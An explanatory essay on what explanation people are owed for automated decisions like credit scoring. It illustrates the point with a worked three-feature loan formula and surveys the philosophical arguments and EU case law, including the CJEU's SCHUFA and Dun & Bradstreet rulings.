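# What kind of explanation a person is owed for an automated decision

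## Automated decisions and a worked example

An automated decision is one that an organisation makes about a person by running a computer model on their information, with little or no human judgement in the individual case. Banks make such decisions about loans, employers about job interviews, and public agencies about benefits. The *decision-maker* is the organisation that makes the decision or supplies the score behind it, and the *affected person* is the person it concerns. Laws in Europe and the United States require many decision-makers to tell the affected person why they got the result they did. That question has more than one correct answer, even when the model is simple enough to calculate by hand.

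*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) traces the statistical scoring of borrowers to 1941, when David Durand applied it to instalment loans. The German credit bureau SCHUFA now holds data on about 68 million people, almost the country's whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. Opening a current account or signing a mobile phone contract regularly triggers a credit check.

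Banks differ in how far they automate these decisions. In 2025 the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's large banks, held workshops with 13 banks that use AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. According to its *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), staff made the credit-scoring decisions with the model's support, except that some banks automated small retail loans. The banks also differed in what they meant by human involvement. In some cases it meant only that an employee would explain the decision if the customer asked.

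### Features, score and threshold

A model of this kind takes in *features*, which are items of information about the person, such as income. It combines them into a single number, the *score*. The decision-maker then compares the score with a fixed cut-off, the *threshold*, and which side of it the score falls on determines the decision.

For example, a lender might use a model with three features: yearly income and savings, both in thousands of euros, and the number of credit applications the person made in the past year.

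Score = 2 × income + 5 × savings − 10 × credit applications

The lender grants a loan to anyone who scores at least 100. Ana has an income of 40, savings of 2 and 3 applications. Her score is 80 + 10 − 30 = 60, so the lender refuses her. The average applicant has an income of 45, savings of 5 and 1 application, and scores 90 + 25 − 10 = 105, enough for the loan.

The numbers 2, 5 and −10 are the model's weights. A person could have set them by hand, much as a benefits office does when it turns its eligibility rules into software. In lending, a computer more often finds them by searching the records of past borrowers for the weights that best separate those who repaid from those who defaulted. A weight learned this way describes a pattern among other people, but it does not show that applying for credit causes anyone to default or that Ana will default.

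The threshold is a separate choice. In many models the score is an estimated probability of default, so the lender refuses people who score above the threshold. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built such a model from 32,581 loan applications, of which about 22 per cent had ended in default. They set the threshold at 0.362, which best balanced missing defaulters against flagging people who would have repaid, according to a standard statistical measure that they call convenient but economically arbitrary. In their analysis, the threshold affected the lender's costs more than the choice of model did. An applicant with an estimated risk of 40 per cent would fail under their threshold but pass under one of 0.5. Ana, too, would have had her loan with a threshold of 60, on the same record and the same score.

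### Which models a person can read

Ana's formula is a small *points-based score*. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) defines this type as a sum of a few points, each depending on a simple rule about one feature. Real scores are longer but work the same way. SCHUFA introduced a score with twelve criteria on a scale from 100 to 999, and anyone can add up the points. Under SCHUFA's *payment disruption criteria*, a person with no recorded payment default receives 264 points. Someone who has settled a default receives 100, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two. The criterion closest to Ana's third feature counts inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards over twelve months. SCHUFA awards 117 points for none, 82 for one, 44 for two and nothing for three or more.

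A *decision tree* is a sequence of yes-or-no tests, such as whether income is above 30 and, if so, whether savings are above 4. The sequence ends in a number or a verdict, and a person can follow one small tree as easily as a points table. Lenders that use trees, however, tend to use hundreds at once. In gradient boosting, the computer builds trees one after another, fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. Pratama and Tseng combined four such collections, of 300 to 500 trees each, with a neural network. An applicant's record passes through 1,650 trees, and in the deepest collection alone it can go through 4,000 tests. A person can read any one of these tests, but the decision depends on all of them together, which is too much to hold in mind.

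Boosted trees are hard to explain partly because of their size, and partly because they can weigh the same fact differently for different applicants. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of someone who has drawn 85 per cent of their available credit. A conventional scorecard assigns that fact one value, whether the person has a clean fifteen-year history or a two-year history with recent late payments. Boosted trees can assign it a different value in each case, which is partly why they are accurate, but it also means that no table can list what each feature is worth. If each tree has only one test, these differences disappear and the sum of the trees can be written as a points table. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* uses this method to build scores that are learned from data but that a person can still check.

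A *large language model* is harder to read than either. It is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it takes no fixed list of features. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) obtained a mortgage decision from one by describing the applicant in a text prompt and blocking every output except two letters, one for approval and one for denial. The numbers the model assigned to those two letters served as the decision. Such a model gets from prompt to letter using billions of adjustable numbers, none of which is the weight of income. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper on financial regulation, cites 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3, which dates from 2020. In ordinary use, such a model also picks each next word partly at random, so the same application can produce different answers.

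Of these models, banks are most likely to use a points score or a collection of decision trees to assess a loan applicant. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that the 13 banks mainly used models based on decision trees for credit scoring. None used generative AI, which includes large language models, for that purpose. The banks cited development time, cost and doubts about its trustworthiness.

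When a lender gives up a model it can read, the reason is usually accuracy. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) compares a simple logistic model, which is close to a points score, with boosted trees on the same loans. One of its measures is the share of defaulters a model catches minus the share of good payers it wrongly flags, taken at the threshold where the difference is largest. That difference was about 29 percentage points for the simple model and 40 for the trees. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that such gains are general. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on data with meaningful features, once analysts have prepared the data properly. A comparison on one set of loans cannot refute that, since more work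 might have improved the simple model. But collections of trees also do moderately better in larger credit benchmarks, and many lenders evidently think the gain is worth having.

Secrecy can also make a model a "black box". Rudin uses the term for both functions too complicated for anyone to comprehend and functions that a company keeps secret. If Ana's lender does not disclose its formula, a formula with three multiplications is as closed to her as a model with 1,650 trees.

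### Explaining one result and explaining the whole model

An explanation can be *local*, covering a single result, or *global*, covering the model's behaviour in general. "You lost 30 points for your three applications" is a local explanation of Ana's result, while "each application takes off 10 points" is a global explanation of the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that developers and regulators mostly need global explanations, whereas a customer who has just been refused wants to know about that refusal.

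Experience with SCHUFA's new score suggests that a general account of how a model works can fail to explain a particular person's result, even when the model is readable. The points table is public, yet from March to May 2026 vzbv collected complaints from people who could not find out why their rating had dropped when neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. The complaints are a selection of striking cases and do not show how common the problem is. The table explains a person's present score, but these people were asking why their rating under the new system differed from their rating under the old one. A table for the new system alone cannot explain that difference.

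Explanations also differ in where they come from. An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, so the calculation can serve as the explanation. For other models, decision-makers turn to a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method computes after the decision. A typical method feeds the model many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record and records how the score changes. It may then list how much each feature contributed (a feature attribution) or search for the smallest change that would have reversed the result. Because the method doesn't use the trees or the network inside the model, its explanation is an inference about the model and may be wrong. Ana's formula doesn't carry this risk because it is the model's actual calculation.

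The two are easy to confuse in practice. Most of the banks in the ECB's workshops said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, even though the models combine hundreds of decision trees. For this they relied on expert review and on tools that estimate how much each input contributes. Other banks could name the main risk factors behind a result but could not retrace the process. The ECB found that the banks had no shared understanding of what explaining a model means.

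### Why the lender refused Ana

Suppose now that Ana's lender is willing to tell her anything she likes. She asks why it refused her.

It can show Ana the formula and the calculation: 80 + 10 − 30 = 60, which is less than 100. This fully explains how the model produced the result, but she has to work out for herself which part matters, and it gives no reason for the weights. SCHUFA, for comparison, defends counting inquiries on statistical grounds, saying that people who apply for and take out many new cards and accounts default on payments more often.

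Or it can name the factors that hurt her most. To do this it has to compare her with somebody, and the average applicant is a natural choice.

| Feature | Ana | Ana's points | Average applicant | Average applicant's points | Points Ana loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 80 | 45 | 90 | 10 |
| Savings | 2 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 15 |
| Credit applications | 3 | −30 | 1 | −10 | 20 |
| Total | | 60 | | 105 | 45 |

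Her credit applications come first, then her savings, then her income.

The lender can also tell Ana what would have changed the result. She was 40 points short, and either savings of 10 instead of 2 or an income of 60 instead of 40 would have closed the gap. Fewer applications would not have been enough, because even with none she would have scored 90. The top factor on the list is therefore the only one of the three that could not have got her the loan by itself, and if she takes the list as advice and only stops applying for credit, she will be refused again.

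With this formula, she can at least be sure that saving more than the suggested amount does no harm. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how an applicant who goes beyond the suggested change can be refused again when the model is a random forest, another kind of many-tree model.

Finally, the lender can explain the decision by comparing Ana with someone it accepted. Suppose this person has the same income as Ana, savings of 8 and 2 applications, for a score of 80 + 40 − 20 = 100. Savings account for 30 points of the 40-point difference between their scores, applications for 10 and income for none. Savings now rank first among the reasons, although nothing about Ana or the model has changed.

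The same thing happens in more realistic models. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records and examined a refused applicant who had a recent serious late payment and had used 53 per cent of the available credit. When they compared this applicant with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the late payment contributed most to the gap in scores. When they compared the applicant with those who had passed with more similar payment histories, and who had used 27 per cent of their credit on average, credit use contributed most.

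Every figure in Ana's case follows exactly from one line of arithmetic, so the differences between the four answers can't be due to an opaque model or a faulty explanation method. The lender could truthfully send her any of the four. The rest of the text is about which one it owes her, beginning with the reasons for thinking it owes her one at all.

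## Why an explanation might be owed

Philosophers who ask whether a lender owes Ana an explanation mostly start from Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022), though critics have disputed every step of its argument. Vredenburgh argues about what decision-makers morally ought to do, whether or not a law requires it. She understands a right as a limit on what powerful people and institutions may do at their own discretion, and she sets three conditions for such a limit. It must protect an interest that is important, widely shared and under threat, it must do so better than the alternatives would, and the burden it imposes must be tolerable, by which she means that nobody could reasonably reject it.

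### The interest in informed self-advocacy

The interest she has in mind is *informed self-advocacy*, a cluster of abilities that people need to look after themselves inside an institution. They need to be able to have some say in its rules, plan around those rules (for example, by spending two years getting the qualifications for a job), and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Planning depends partly on accountability, because long-term plans make sense only for people who can expect to get mistakes corrected.

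One of Vredenburgh's examples comes from Washington, D.C., where a school reform that began in 2009 introduced a model for scoring teachers. The city used the scores when deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and its maker kept it secret, and the teachers could find nobody to explain the dismissals. A teacher in that position cannot tell whether the score was a mistake or what to do differently in the next job.

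Vredenburgh thinks the interest carries most weight in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. In these institutions, a few people make rules for many, and knowledge of the rules is scattered across departments where outsiders can't access it. Private companies count too if they distribute goods that people need for a fair chance in life, and credit is often such a good. But she does not think that everyone with power over another person owes them an explanation. A government office with secret rules threatens the interest in the same way even if it uses no computers. The article opens with Josef K., the character in Kafka's *The Trial* who is arrested and executed without ever learning the charge.

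People may care about this interest and still do little to protect it. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) points out that very few ordinary people in Europe have ever used their right to request the data an organisation holds on them, and predicts that even fewer would ask for an explanation. Vredenburgh accepts that people have other things to do and concludes that they need help. Low take-up counts against any version of the right that leaves everything to the person who has just been refused.

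### Why explanations, and which kind

Her next premise is that people need two kinds of explanation to advocate for themselves. To argue about a rule or challenge its use, a person needs a *normative explanation*, which states the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, a person needs a *causal explanation*, which combines the rule with general facts about what causes the outcome it rewards, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay. Both are about rules and populations, and neither has to show how one person's result was calculated.

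Ana's lender could meet this demand without telling her that she scored 60. It would say that it adds up income, savings and recent credit applications, explain why it counts each, and describe what helps people repay. The factors that raise a score might differ from those that help people repay. Ana scores higher if she makes fewer applications, but if the formula's weights reflect only a pattern among past borrowers, making fewer may not help her repay a loan.

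Do people need explanations, though, or would evidence of wrongdoing be enough? Vredenburgh considers the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down. All the applications involved a personality test, and a friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. He had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier, and no employer had complained about his behaviour since. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination.

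No employer had explained anything to Behm. His father acted on one piece of evidence, which was much easier to get than an explanation. Vredenburgh replies by imagining applicants like Behm whose fathers are not lawyers. Most would not have complained if they had learned only that they had scored red, because laypeople seldom know why an employer treats a feature as relevant and so can't see what is wrong with using it. She also gives the example of an applicant who loses a job over a poor credit score. The applicant is unlikely to know that the employer reads the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign.

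Kyle Behm's case shows that evidence alone often isn't enough. It gives weaker support to the claim that people are owed explanations, since others in his position lack a lawyer as much as they lack a reason for their rejection. According to Huang and Grote's *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), Behm would have needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview, and to show that his illness caused the bad result and had little bearing on the work. He could point to his record in earlier jobs, but someone with the same test result, the same explanation and a worse record could not. Vredenburgh herself says that discrimination may be special, and that the case does not show that employers must explain most of their hiring decisions.

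Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, agree that sometimes only an explanation would show that a decision was unjustified, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. In other cases, in their view, an explanation is unnecessary, impossible to obtain or worse than some other safeguard. It is hard to know how rare cases of the first kind are, because a mistake that only an explanation would expose stays hidden without one.

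An Australian case that Vredenburgh discusses suggests that such mistakes can be numerous. The government used an algorithm to detect overpaid welfare benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it sent false debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. After campaigners publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without knowing the details of their own calculation. An auditor might have found the same flaw, but each recipient had to show that their own income had been uneven, and they had no reason to do so until they knew the method.

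Other critics doubt that laypeople can use the explanations they are given. Huang and Grote summarise an argument that Thomas Grote made earlier with Norbert Paulo, in *A Minimalist Account of the Right To Explanation* (2025). Grote and Paulo argue that a person needs both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field to interpret an explanation of an algorithm correctly, and that most people have neither. They would have independent institutions establish that a model is safe, much as such institutions do for medicines.

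Vredenburgh argues that institutions should provide free experts and advocates. She cites Indiana, which automated its welfare applications in a pilot programme. Applicants were refused for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing. Huang and Grote add that some explanations are easy to understand. Children learn to reason about what would have happened otherwise between the ages of five and twelve, so most adults can understand that a higher income would have got them a loan. They may still not know whether this gives them grounds for complaint, so Huang and Grote also recommend caseworkers.

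Elanor Taylor's *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2024) raises a different problem, which is that an automated system may have no reasons to give. Suppose a bank refuses someone a mortgage because they lack a long loan history. The bank might count loan history because it indicates responsible borrowing, or merely because it correlates with wealth, which would be less fair. The applicant needs to know which, but Taylor compares asking the model for its reasons to asking a cloud to explain why it rained.

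The objection is weaker against a normative explanation of Vredenburgh's kind, because the bank would supply the reasons. Taylor allows that a model might have reasons by proxy, through the company using it, but objects that companies usually keep these reasons secret. A right to explanation could end that secrecy. The objection still applies when nobody at the company chose the rule. If a computer found the weight of −10 for each of Ana's applications, the bank's only reason for using that weight may be that it predicts default.

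Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that understanding why a decision is correct does more for fairness, trust and planning than understanding how the algorithm works. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, likewise hold that people who want to contest a decision need its rationale as well as information about the system. Common explanation methods may provide neither. Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that these methods often cannot help people plan, reveal the actual reasons for a decision or support a judgement of blame.

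### Whether the cost is tolerable

Vredenburgh presents the problem of cost as a dilemma. A simple explanation may leave out what matters, while an accurate one may be too complicated for anyone who can't afford an expert. A lender could tailor each explanation to its recipient, but it would then have to collect a lot of data about people and document every detail of its decisions. She would instead require only a high-level description of the rules, along with the free experts. The lender can keep using a complex model and explain its decisions with simpler rules that approximate the model.

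An approximation can be wrong about the person who asks, and Vredenburgh concedes that it may give people a false sense of understanding. She therefore varies the duty with the stakes. When little is at stake, the right does not apply. When a high-stakes decision distributes benefits, such as jobs, fairly abstract explanations will do. When it imposes harms or withholds something people are entitled to, she would forbid opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to meet the rules. She treats credit as an entitlement, so a lender that used 1,650 trees might have to stop using them if nobody could tell applicants what counts in their favour.

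Taylor expects the burden to be much greater. Taking the case for explanation seriously would mean examining companies and public bodies far more closely than anyone ever examined actuaries or bank managers, and overhauling banking, medicine, policing and other fields. Taylor thinks the argument for the right has to be very strong to justify such an overhaul, but does not think the burden refutes that argument. Vredenburgh points to duties that institutions already meet. For example, British guidance on workplace discipline requires clear rules and a record of the reasons for any action, and American credit law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal.

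The two estimates differ so much partly because they are for different kinds of explanation. Taylor has in mind one that identifies what made the difference to a particular decision, in as much detail as the person's purpose requires. Vredenburgh asks for general rules, which are easier to provide but leave Ana to work out why she fell short.

Explanations can also make decisions worse. Cordasco and Véliz (2026), writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, argue that an explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is true and others can check it. In open-ended settings, where decision-makers have to discover what makes a good choice, both requirements conflict with making accurate decisions. They conclude that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to an explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may still require one in some cases. Their objection seems stronger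 against explaining hiring decisions than against explaining Ana's refusal, because a lender decides in advance that it wants to predict whether people will repay.

Taylor would rather judge automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to act, even if nobody knows how it does so. Taylor leaves open how well this would protect individuals. A review of a hundred thousand loans could reveal a bias against a group, but it probably wouldn't show that the lender had copied down Ana's savings wrongly.

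### Whether machines should meet a stricter standard than people

Several of these objections rest on a comparison with human decision-makers, who often can't say accurately why they decided as they did. John Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), suspect a double standard. They argue that algorithms are in some respects no more opaque than people, and that the law should require the same kind of reasons for algorithmic decisions as it does for human ones, not an account of the algorithms' internal workings. Karlan and Kugelberg also see no justification for singling out automated decisions when comparable policies based on social or natural science don't face the same demand.

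*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out a 2019 argument by Alex London, who observes that doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work. Choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one would leave some patients undiagnosed and send others for needless tests.

Buijsman replies that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions if a person has the final say. In one experiment he cites, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5 per cent of the time alone and 53.9 per cent of the time with advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. The advice did not help because they mostly kept to their own answer when the system disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with the more accurate system did worse and put in less effort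 than those with the less accurate one. These results do not show that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that standard explanation tools made little or no difference in most experiments, though a few explanations designed for a specific task did make a difference.

Taylor reports that Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend the double standard, arguing that automated systems should be more transparent than human beings. One reason for a stricter standard is that a single model can affect many decisions. Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, discusses COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The head of the company behind it could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different measure of fairness. Previously, no individual could do this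 except through legislation or the courts. Vredenburgh adds that explaining an algorithm's decisions is cheaper than explaining a person's, so the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people.

The charge of a double standard is most convincing against people who want to see inside the model, since nobody expects to see inside a loan officer's brain. It has little force against Vredenburgh's main argument, which applies equally to offices and algorithms whose workings are secret. Officials may misjudge their own motives and still be able to state the rule they applied.

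### Other grounds for the duty

Self-advocacy may be the wrong basis for the duty to explain, or only part of it. Lazar bases the duty on the power organisations exercise when they use computer systems to govern people, that is, to settle, apply and enforce an institution's norms. Lazar argues that this power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can find out whether those who govern them do so properly and have the authority to do it. The powerful therefore owe explanations to the whole community, and would owe them even if every individual were content. Lazar regards this argument as complementary to Vredenburgh's. It fits a credit bureau with records on nearly every adult in Germany better than it fits one small lender, and it supports making rules and results public more than sending Ana a letter.

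David Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* (2025) that decision-makers owe a duty of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using an opaque system can violate it. On this view, a lender that does not understand why it is refusing Ana may be wronging her, whether or not she asks for an explanation. If so, a well-written letter would not correct that, because the lender would still not understand its decision.

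According to Huang and Grote, Samuel Dishaw's *The right to justification* (2025) holds that justifying an algorithmic decision means giving the reasons for that particular decision. General rules of the kind Vredenburgh asks for would then not be enough. Ana's lender would have to tell her which facts about her counted against her, not only which facts count in general.

Fleur Jongepier and Esther Keymolen argue in *Explanation and Agency* (2022) that people are owed an explanation when a decision they do not understand significantly affects their ability to deliberate and make their own choices, whether a machine or a person made the decision. In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other* (2020), Castro and Rubel argue from autonomy that people need enough information to interpret the world and their place in it. That would give Ana a claim to an explanation even if she never applied for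 a loan again and had no mistake to correct. Self-advocacy would support her claim less strongly, since she would have nothing to plan or challenge.

### Three purposes of an explanation

These arguments support different explanations partly because the explanations serve different purposes. Huang and Grote distinguish three. *Justification* is about whether the decision-maker should be using the model at all. *Recourse* is about getting a better decision in future. *Contestation* is about getting a past decision reviewed, corrected or revoked.

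Ana's lender has the burden of justifying its formula. It would have to show how well the score has separated people who repaid from people who defaulted, whether it works equally well for different groups, and why the threshold is set at 100. This evidence would be the same if Ana had never applied, and she could not check it without the records of many other borrowers and some training in statistics. Huang and Grote therefore leave the checking to experts and say that the public is entitled to an assurance that the experts have done it.

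For recourse, Ana needs to know what to change. Savings of 10 or an income of 60 would have got her the loan, and she can act on that without knowing why the lender counts savings or whether it should. But she has to trust that the formula is sound and will still apply when she reapplies. Recourse in this sense is cooperative, because the applicant accepts the rules and tries to meet them.

Contesting a decision is adversarial, and Ana has to find the mistake herself. Huang and Grote think she should only have to show a serious possibility of error to get the decision reviewed, not prove that the lender was wrong. An ordinary explanation can easily fail to give her the evidence for this. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a hypothetical loan applicant who learns that her credit history was insufficient and her debts were too high for her income. She has a reason for the refusal, but no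 evidence that the refusal was wrong.

For this purpose, Ana needs the record that the lender used. Suppose she had savings of 10 when she applied, but the lender entered 2 by mistake. Her correct score is 80 + 50 − 30 = 100, so she should have had the loan. If the lender tells her only that an income of 60 would have been enough, its advice is accurate for the record it holds, but she may spend years trying to earn more without discovering the error. She also needs the formula to tell whether an error changed the result. If her savings really were 2 and the lender had counted three applications when she made two, the correction would raise her score only to 70, which is still too low for the loan.

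Advice and evidence can also involve different features. As Huang and Grote point out, the features that give someone grounds to contest a decision, such as race or sex, are mostly hard to change, so advice to change them would be useless. A lender whose model used sex as a feature could truthfully tell a woman that she would get the loan if she saved more, without revealing that a man with the same income and savings would already have got it.

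## What European law requires to be explained

European law mostly treats an explanation as a way to contest a decision. The central text is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

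A decision-maker may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if European or national law authorises it, or if the affected person explicitly consents. When the decision-maker relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person at least to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone can ask an organisation whether it makes such decisions about them and, if it does, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences it envisages. None of these articles mentions an explanation, but recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't create a right that the articles don't contain.

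### An early dispute over the wording

Scholars argued about this gap before the GDPR applied. In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2017), Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman thought the law would effectively let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They pointed out that legislators had put the explanation only in a recital, and they read Article 15 as a right to learn how a system works in general. On that reading, Ana's lender would only have to tell her that it adds up income, savings and recent credit applications.

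Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights. They also doubted that explaining the system can be separated from explaining the decision. In Ana's case, anyone who knows the formula and her three figures can work out her result.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on what the GDPR means, settled the main question in 2025 by ruling that people have a right to explanation. It first had to decide whether that right covers credit bureaus that calculate scores for other companies.

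### When a score counts as a decision

In July 2018 a woman in Germany applied for a loan of 5,000 euros from TeamBank. SCHUFA, the credit bureau, sent the bank a score of 85.96 per cent, and the bank refused her. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA sent her a general list of the types of data it uses. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) describes how banks used to refer people in this position to SCHUFA, which replied that it only supplied a probability and that the bank made the decision.

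The administrative court in Wiesbaden referred her case to the Court of Justice, which ruled on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21). The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the bureau would not have to explain the score if it had not taken the decision, and the bank usually could not explain a score it had not calculated.

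The ruling also made scoring itself legally risky. Article 22 prohibits automated decisions unless one of its exceptions applies, so a bureau whose scores determine refusals must qualify for one to calculate them. Germany has since passed a law on scoring partly for this reason.

### What the explanation must contain

The Court of Justice of the European Union turned to what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which had told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this was not enough. The company added nothing after that. The city of Vienna, which was responsible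 for enforcing the ruling, still refused to do so on the ground that the company had said enough, and CK sued again.

The Viennese court hearing her case appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. So that CK could check this information, the company would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

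The Court says in paragraph 55 that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it. They can't do this effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. In paragraph 57, the Court therefore recognises a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism behind the decision and the result. A general description of the system, which Wachter and colleagues had thought sufficient, covers only the mechanism.

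Paragraph 58 defines what must be explained as the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result. The word "actually" rules out describing a method that the decision-maker did not use. It also raises a difficulty for Vredenburgh's proposal that lenders explain a complex model with simpler rules that approximate it. If the rules give a different result from the model for the person who asks, they do not describe what the lender did in that case. The Court did not discuss approximations, so it is unclear how close one would have to be.

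The Court did not require everything on the expert's list. According to paragraph 59, neither "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Ana's formula might still satisfy it, since she can do the arithmetic herself, but a printout of 1,650 decision trees would not. Paragraph 61 adds that the person must be able to understand which of their data the decision-maker used, and that the complexity of the calculation does not excuse the decision-maker from explaining it. Some critics doubt that technical explanation methods can meet this demand.

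In paragraph 62, the Court suggests that a national court could find this requirement met if the person is told how far the result would have differed had their data been different. This answers the question of what would have changed the decision. The Court does not require this answer, so others remain possible.

The suggestion can also mean two things. Ana's lender could tell her that savings of 10 would have got her the loan, which gives her a target, or that every additional thousand euros of savings adds five points. With the second answer she can work out the effect of any change, but she needs to know the threshold to tell whether it would be enough. A credit bureau may be able to give only the second answer, because the lender or phone company that buys the score decides what to do with it.

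The Court also considered two conflicting assessments of CK's credit. According to the Viennese court, the information that Dun & Bradstreet gave CK, including a score, showed very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal showed that she could not be relied on to pay 10 euros a month. If the company had withheld the real profile, the Court said, CK could obtain it under her right of access to her own data (paragraph 64), and the company would also have to explain the difference between the two results (paragraph 65). That explanation would tell her why she got the unfavourable result rather than the favourable one the company had shown her.

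The judgment therefore uses all three kinds of explanation, but it doesn't rank them or require every decision-maker to provide all three. Only paragraph 58 states the general rule. A company could perhaps comply with that rule by following paragraph 62 alone, even though telling a person what would have changed a result doesn't explain how the model works.

The explanation also does not have to reveal every mistake. The Court separates the right to an explanation from the right to a copy of one's data, which comes from another part of Article 15. If Ana's lender had entered her savings wrongly, an explanation of how it weighs savings might not reveal the error, but a copy of her data would, so she would be wise to ask for both.

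The Viennese court had warned that a company could give false information if the affected person could not verify it. The Court of Justice requires the explanation to describe what the company actually did, but it does not state in its answer that CK must be able to verify this herself. The expert's list of other scores would have given her a way to check.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law supported the company, because paragraph 4(6) of the country's data protection act generally excluded access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a member state cannot rule out access in advance with a general rule like this. The GDPR protects trade secrets, but under recital 63 that protection must not lead to a refusal of all information.

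Under paragraphs 74 to 76, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the competent data protection authority or court. That body weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the affected person may see. It may order full or partial disclosure, but no more than is needed to protect the person's rights.

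This makes it harder to use secrecy as a complete defence, but it doesn't give the applicant the formula. It also shifts some of the scrutiny from the applicant to officials and judges, who are better able to call in an expert. An applicant who receives only a letter claiming secrecy has to start a dispute before anyone checks the claim. CK was still waiting in 2025, more than five years after she first won in court.

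Not all national courts changed their approach immediately. Five weeks after the judgment, LG München II (2025), a regional court in Bavaria, dismissed a claim against the user or producer of a score on several grounds. According to the published headnotes, no automated decision had taken place, and the defendant could in any case invoke trade secrecy for its algorithm.

### The 85.96 per cent score

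The case of the woman whom TeamBank had refused went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which ruled in her favour in November 2025, more than seven years after the refusal. The judgment runs to 137 pages, according to PPC Land, a news site about marketing and data law. Under the ruling, SCHUFA must explain why her particular data produced a score of 85.96 per cent, and a general account of its methods is not enough.

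The court specified the content in more detail than the Court of Justice had. SCHUFA must:

- identify the categories of personal data that it used, and say whether information about her neighbourhood played a part
- explain why those categories help to predict whether someone will pay
- rank the factors by their influence on the score, starting with the strongest
- explain how changes to individual items would alter the score
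- explain why 85.96 per cent counted as a "significantly increased to high risk"

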